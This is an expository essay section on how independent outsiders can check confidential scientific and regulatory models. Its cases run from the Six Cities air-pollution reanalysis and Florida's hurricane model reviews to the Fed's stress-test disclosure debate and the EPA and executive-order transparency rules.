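The owners of confidential data can give all of it to one independent group. The best-known example is the reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution. Dockery and colleagues had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard refused because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, but it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

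The institute was well placed to do this because the EPA and the motor industry funded it jointly, so neither side could easily accuse it of working for the other. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which received the data from both studies under confidentiality agreements. The team first checked a sample of the computer records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and reran the published analyses. It then reanalysed the data using many other models and extra variables.

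Krewski and colleagues' audit, published in 2000, found some mistakes, such as follow-up that had ended too early for some of the Six Cities participants. Correcting them raised the excess death rate from 26% to 28% in the Six Cities study and from 17% to 18% in the cancer society study. Refitting the models was more informative. It showed that pollution had a stronger effect among people with less education, which the original papers had not reported. In the cancer society data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to particles alone.

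This check was as complete as any in the published record, since the team could rerun the analysis, re-fit the models and inspect the records themselves. But it was slow, and the results came out three years after the EPA had set its limits. Only one team, chosen by an intermediary, got the data, so the check persuaded mostly people who trusted the intermediary. In 2013, thirteen years after the reanalysis, a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for the same data.

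### Inspecting a private model

Commercial secrets need a different arrangement, because their owners object to competitors seeing them, not checkers. Florida has dealt with this problem since the 1990s. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry began setting premiums with computer models that simulate thousands of years of storms and estimate the damage to each house. A few private firms owned the models. In 1995 the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models insurers could use to justify their rates.

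The commission publishes standards covering the models' meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial calculations and software. A modelling firm submits a public document explaining how it meets them, including results for a set of hypothetical houses and past hurricanes that every firm has to model. A team of specialists then visits the firm's offices to examine its unpublished code, data and internal tests. The commission can discuss trade secrets in closed session but votes in public on whether to accept the model.

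The common test cases let anyone compare the models without seeing inside them. Only the visiting team can find out why the models differ, and the public has to trust its findings. A model can also meet the standards for acceptance without being accurate, and accepted models can give noticeably different losses for the same place. Florida partly makes up for these limits by funding a public model. A group led by Florida International University developed it, and the state's insurance regulator can use it to check insurers' rate requests.

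Outsiders can also run a model without receiving a copy. *Programmable Interface for Statistical & Simulation Models (PRISM)* (Adibi, Harvard and Sadatsafavi, 2022) describes a service that hosts health models online. The user sends inputs and gets back outputs, while the code and any patient data behind it can stay on the server. In the paper's example, the user enters the details of a 70-year-old male smoker, including his height, weight and lung capacity. The model predicts that the amount of air he can blow out in one second will fall from 2.5 litres to 1.36 over 15 years if he keeps smoking and to 1.85 if he stops. Each user has a personal key, which lets the owner limit access and stop anyone from overloading the server.

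Letting outsiders run a hosted model allows them to do a sensitivity analysis of any input the owner lets them change. An outsider could have found CovidSim's odd result about school closures this way, without the 20 gigabytes of memory needed to run the model. Adibi and colleagues argue that such access is useful even for open models, since few people other than the developers can judge a complex model from its code. But a hosted model may contain assumptions that users cannot change, and changing the other inputs will not reveal them. Users also cannot tell whether a strange answer comes from a bug.

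### Publishing everything

Long-range energy models have less need for partial access, since they contain no patient data and are not used to test anyone. In 2012, DeCarolis and colleagues argued for opening them completely, including the exact data and settings of each published run. They pointed out that journal referees do not run the models or read the code, but compare the results with earlier work and their own intuition. They also noted that advisers to the European Commission had asked it to open PRIMES, a proprietary model that supplied key results for the Commission's energy plan to 2050.

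They thought a small group of expert users, rather than crowds of volunteers testing every model, would be enough to find bugs and test how far the conclusions depend on particular assumptions. A better objection to their proposal is that publishing files can achieve very little if nobody outside can use them.

One example is the National Energy Modeling System, which the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, uses to produce its long-term projections. The model's code is public, but DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) admit in *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* that the model "remains difficult to understand and use". DeCarolis was running the agency at the time. Staff have been adding to the model for 30 years in a mixture of programming languages. It solves each part of the energy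 system in turn, passes the prices and quantities to the next part, and repeats until they agree, so one slow part holds up the whole run. The only way to study uncertainty is to set up and run scenarios one by one, which is difficult even for the EIA.

In 2022 the agency began Project BlueSky, a replacement model that it wants to be transparent and easier to change. Users would be able to run one part of the energy system in full detail and simplify the rest, or simplify everything and run the model many times to measure the uncertainty. All the parts would be in one programming language. If this works, an outsider who doubts the EIA's assumptions about electric cars, for example, could test them without first learning three decades of old code. The 2024 paper describes a framework still under development, so it is evidence of the agency's intentions but not of whether outsiders check the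 new model more than the old one.

### Bank stress tests and the fear of gaming

The Federal Reserve has argued carefully for secrecy in its bank stress tests. Each year it estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, using 21 linked models and the banks' confidential records. These estimates affect how much capital each bank must hold. If a bank's capital would fall from 13% to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and it plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5%, its stress capital buffer is 3.5%.

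The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019) describes what might happen if banks knew the formulas. Suppose the model assumes that one kind of loan would lose 4% in a recession and another 8%, when both would really lose 8%. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first cuts its projected losses by $2 billion, but its losses in a real recession would be the same. If all the large banks did this, they would hold the same loans with underestimated losses and get into trouble together. The Fed also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks copied its models instead of building their own and so missed risks specific to their business.

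It therefore chose partial disclosure in 2019, and kept to it for six years.

| Period | What the Fed published about its models | What an outside expert could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | General descriptions, in an appendix to the yearly results | Question the broad approach |
| 2019 to 2025 | Also the main equations, lists of variables, and projected losses on groups of loans and on hypothetical portfolios | Run another model on the same hypothetical loans and compare the losses |
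| From October 2025 | The equations, variables and coefficients of each model, with its assumptions, its limitations and the alternatives considered | Rebuild the models and vary their assumptions |

The hypothetical portfolios resemble the test cases that Florida sets for hurricane modellers. They were a reasonable compromise, but they covered only the largest loan portfolios and depended on what the Fed's contracts with data suppliers allowed. Earlier descriptions had so little detail that the Heritage Foundation's *Transparency Still Important Concern with Dodd–Frank* complained that outsiders could not even tell how many models there were.

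In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models, and bank lobby groups sued it the same month for more openness. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that the two sides paused the case in May 2025 after the Fed agreed to full disclosure. The Fed published the models on 24 October. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that disclosure would make the tests more credible, bring in criticism from academics and analysts, help banks plan, and let investors judge banks better. The Fed accepted that banks could more easily arrange their business around the models, but judged the benefits greater. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said she was disappointed that disclosure had taken a lawsuit, according to the ABA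 Banking Journal (2025), which is published by one of the groups that sued.

Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the Fed's proposals. His most practical objection, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), is that banks will use their comments to complain about any assumption that raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that are too lenient, so the models will weaken over the years. He also points out that the Fed did not try to estimate how much gaming would lower capital, and that it asked the public whether disclosure was wise while disclosing the models, when it was too late to take them back.

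Barr is right that the size of the gaming effect is unknown, but that weakens the case on both sides. Secrecy can also do harm. In a 2023 paper on model secrecy, which the Fed cites, Leitner and Williams show that a bank facing an unknown test may avoid lending that would benefit society, in case the test penalises it. Whether this harm is greater than the harm from gaming depends on facts about banks that nobody has measured well.

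A published model can also go out of date. Before the 2008 crisis, a regulator called OFHEO tested the capital of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, with a model it had published in full. Both firms passed until shortly before the government had to rescue them. One commenter on the disclosure plan that the Fed proposed in December 2017 argued that full disclosure had made the test ineffective. But a 2015 study by Frame and colleagues, which the Fed's 2025 proposal cites for its example of a stale model, puts much of the blame on the regulator for leaving the model unchanged for years while the mortgage market changed, and for testing too mild a fall in house prices. The rule-making process made the model hard to update, and this was a bigger problem than companies being able to read it.

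The Fed's new process carries some of that risk, because it has to publish any material change, invite comments and answer them before using it. There was an early sign of this in February 2026. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it would keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr dissented again. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calls the frozen buffers the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze may not have weakened the banks that year. In June their capital fell by less in the test than in any year since 2020, as Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports, so new buffers would probably have been lower on average. (The scenario may have helped, since Barr had called the proposed version mild by past standards.)

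The Fed also took some precautions against gaming. It moved the date of the balance sheets it tests from 31 December to 30 September, so that banks cannot adjust them after seeing the year's scenario, though this makes the figures three months older. For trading losses, it proposed choosing the test date from a whole year instead of a five-month window, which makes it harder for a bank to arrange to look safe on that date. These measures work against short-term window dressing but do not stop a bank from gradually shifting its lending towards loans that get favourable results in the models.

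Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again voting against. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 it will average two years' results when setting buffers, which it expects to halve their yearly swings without changing overall requirements much. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the Fed will count the worse one. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

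Two provisions of the final framework came from the comments, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*. But the arrangement favours the banks over other outsiders. A bank can come close to rerunning its own result by using the published equations with its own loan records. Academics do not have the loan records, so they cannot re-fit the models to the data or reproduce any bank's figure.

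A Florida-style inspection would have reversed this by showing the models and records to independent experts, under confidentiality, but not to the banks. The Fed had something similar in a council of academics, which it set up in 2012 to advise on how it validates its models. But because the members advise the Fed, they are not fully outside experts, and their private assurances did not satisfy the banks. The Fed also refused on principle to tell banks anything about the test that it did not tell the public, so once it had lost the argument for secrecy, it could inform them only through full publication.

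### Rules that demand openness

Most of these schemes depend on an institution being willing to give outsiders access. American politicians have repeatedly tried to make openness compulsory, usually with the Six Cities study in mind. The Shelby Amendment, a 1998 law, let the public request data from some federally funded research. Several bills in the 2010s would have stopped the EPA from relying on studies whose data were not public, but none became law.

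The EPA then tried to do much the same by regulation. It proposed a rule in 2018 and issued the final version in January 2021, two weeks before President Trump left office. Under the rule, when the agency wrote important regulations, it would have to give greater weight to studies of how a pollutant's dose affects health if their data were available for independent validation. The head of the EPA could grant exceptions.

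Supporters of the rule argued that people who pay for expensive regulations should be able to check the evidence for them, and pointed to how often published findings failed to replicate. Reruns of published analyses give them some support, because researchers who can get an author's files do find errors. Supporters could also say that the final rule gave studies with closed data less weight without banning them, and that a revised draft in 2020 would have counted data that qualified researchers could access under restrictions.

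Scientific and medical organisations feared that the rule would in practice push aside the best studies of people, which follow thousands of participants for decades under a promise to keep their records confidential. Many participants have died, so the researchers cannot easily get permission to release the records. Studies without confidential records, such as those on animals, would gain weight for a reason unrelated to their quality. Complying could also be expensive. In 2015 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that one of the earlier bills would cost the EPA about $250 million a year at first.

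The critics have the better argument, as the Six Cities reanalysis showed. The data were closed to the public, yet an independent team had checked them more thoroughly than outsiders check most open datasets. After that check, the study would have met a requirement that a qualified outsider had been able to test it, but not a requirement that its data be available to everyone. But the supporters were right that the EPA should not rely on a study that no outsider has checked or could check, and Six Cities was such a study when the agency set its limits in 1997.

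The courts never had to settle that question. On 27 January 2021 a federal judge in Montana ruled that the rule was substantive, not procedural, so the EPA had been wrong to put it into effect immediately. The law the agency had relied on covers only procedural rules. The new administration asked the judge to strike the rule down, and he did so on 1 February.

President Trump returned to the idea on 23 May 2025 with a government-wide executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It calls for science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review. It tells agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, along with the models' source code where applicable. Staff may not withhold such a model as an internal deliberation unless the agency head approves in writing. For forecasts, this goes further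 than the UK Inquiry's Recommendation 4, which mentions neither data nor code.

The order also makes two exceptions that reflect the disputes above. Agencies have to publish only what the law permits, so privacy law still protects medical records. And they need not publish the risk models they use to choose whom to investigate, presumably for the same reason the Fed gave about gaming, that the targets would learn how to avoid investigation.

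Many scientists accept the order's principles but distrust its enforcement. Each agency head names a senior official, who may be a political appointee, to handle alleged violations. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter warning that these officials could use the order to discard findings they disliked. Fears about confidential health studies also returned. The order does not exclude these studies, but an official could call one irreproducible because its records are closed.

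So far agencies have mostly applied the order through plans and procedures. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and agencies including the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation published their plans that August. The NIH could build on its existing policy, which since 2023 has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data. The agencies' plans describe what they expect of researchers and staff, so they cannot show whether officials will use the order to release government models or to set aside inconvenient studies. Neither the order nor the 2021 rule provided a place where outsiders could analyse confidential records. OpenSAFELY and the Health Effects Institute had to build such places before outsiders could check anything.
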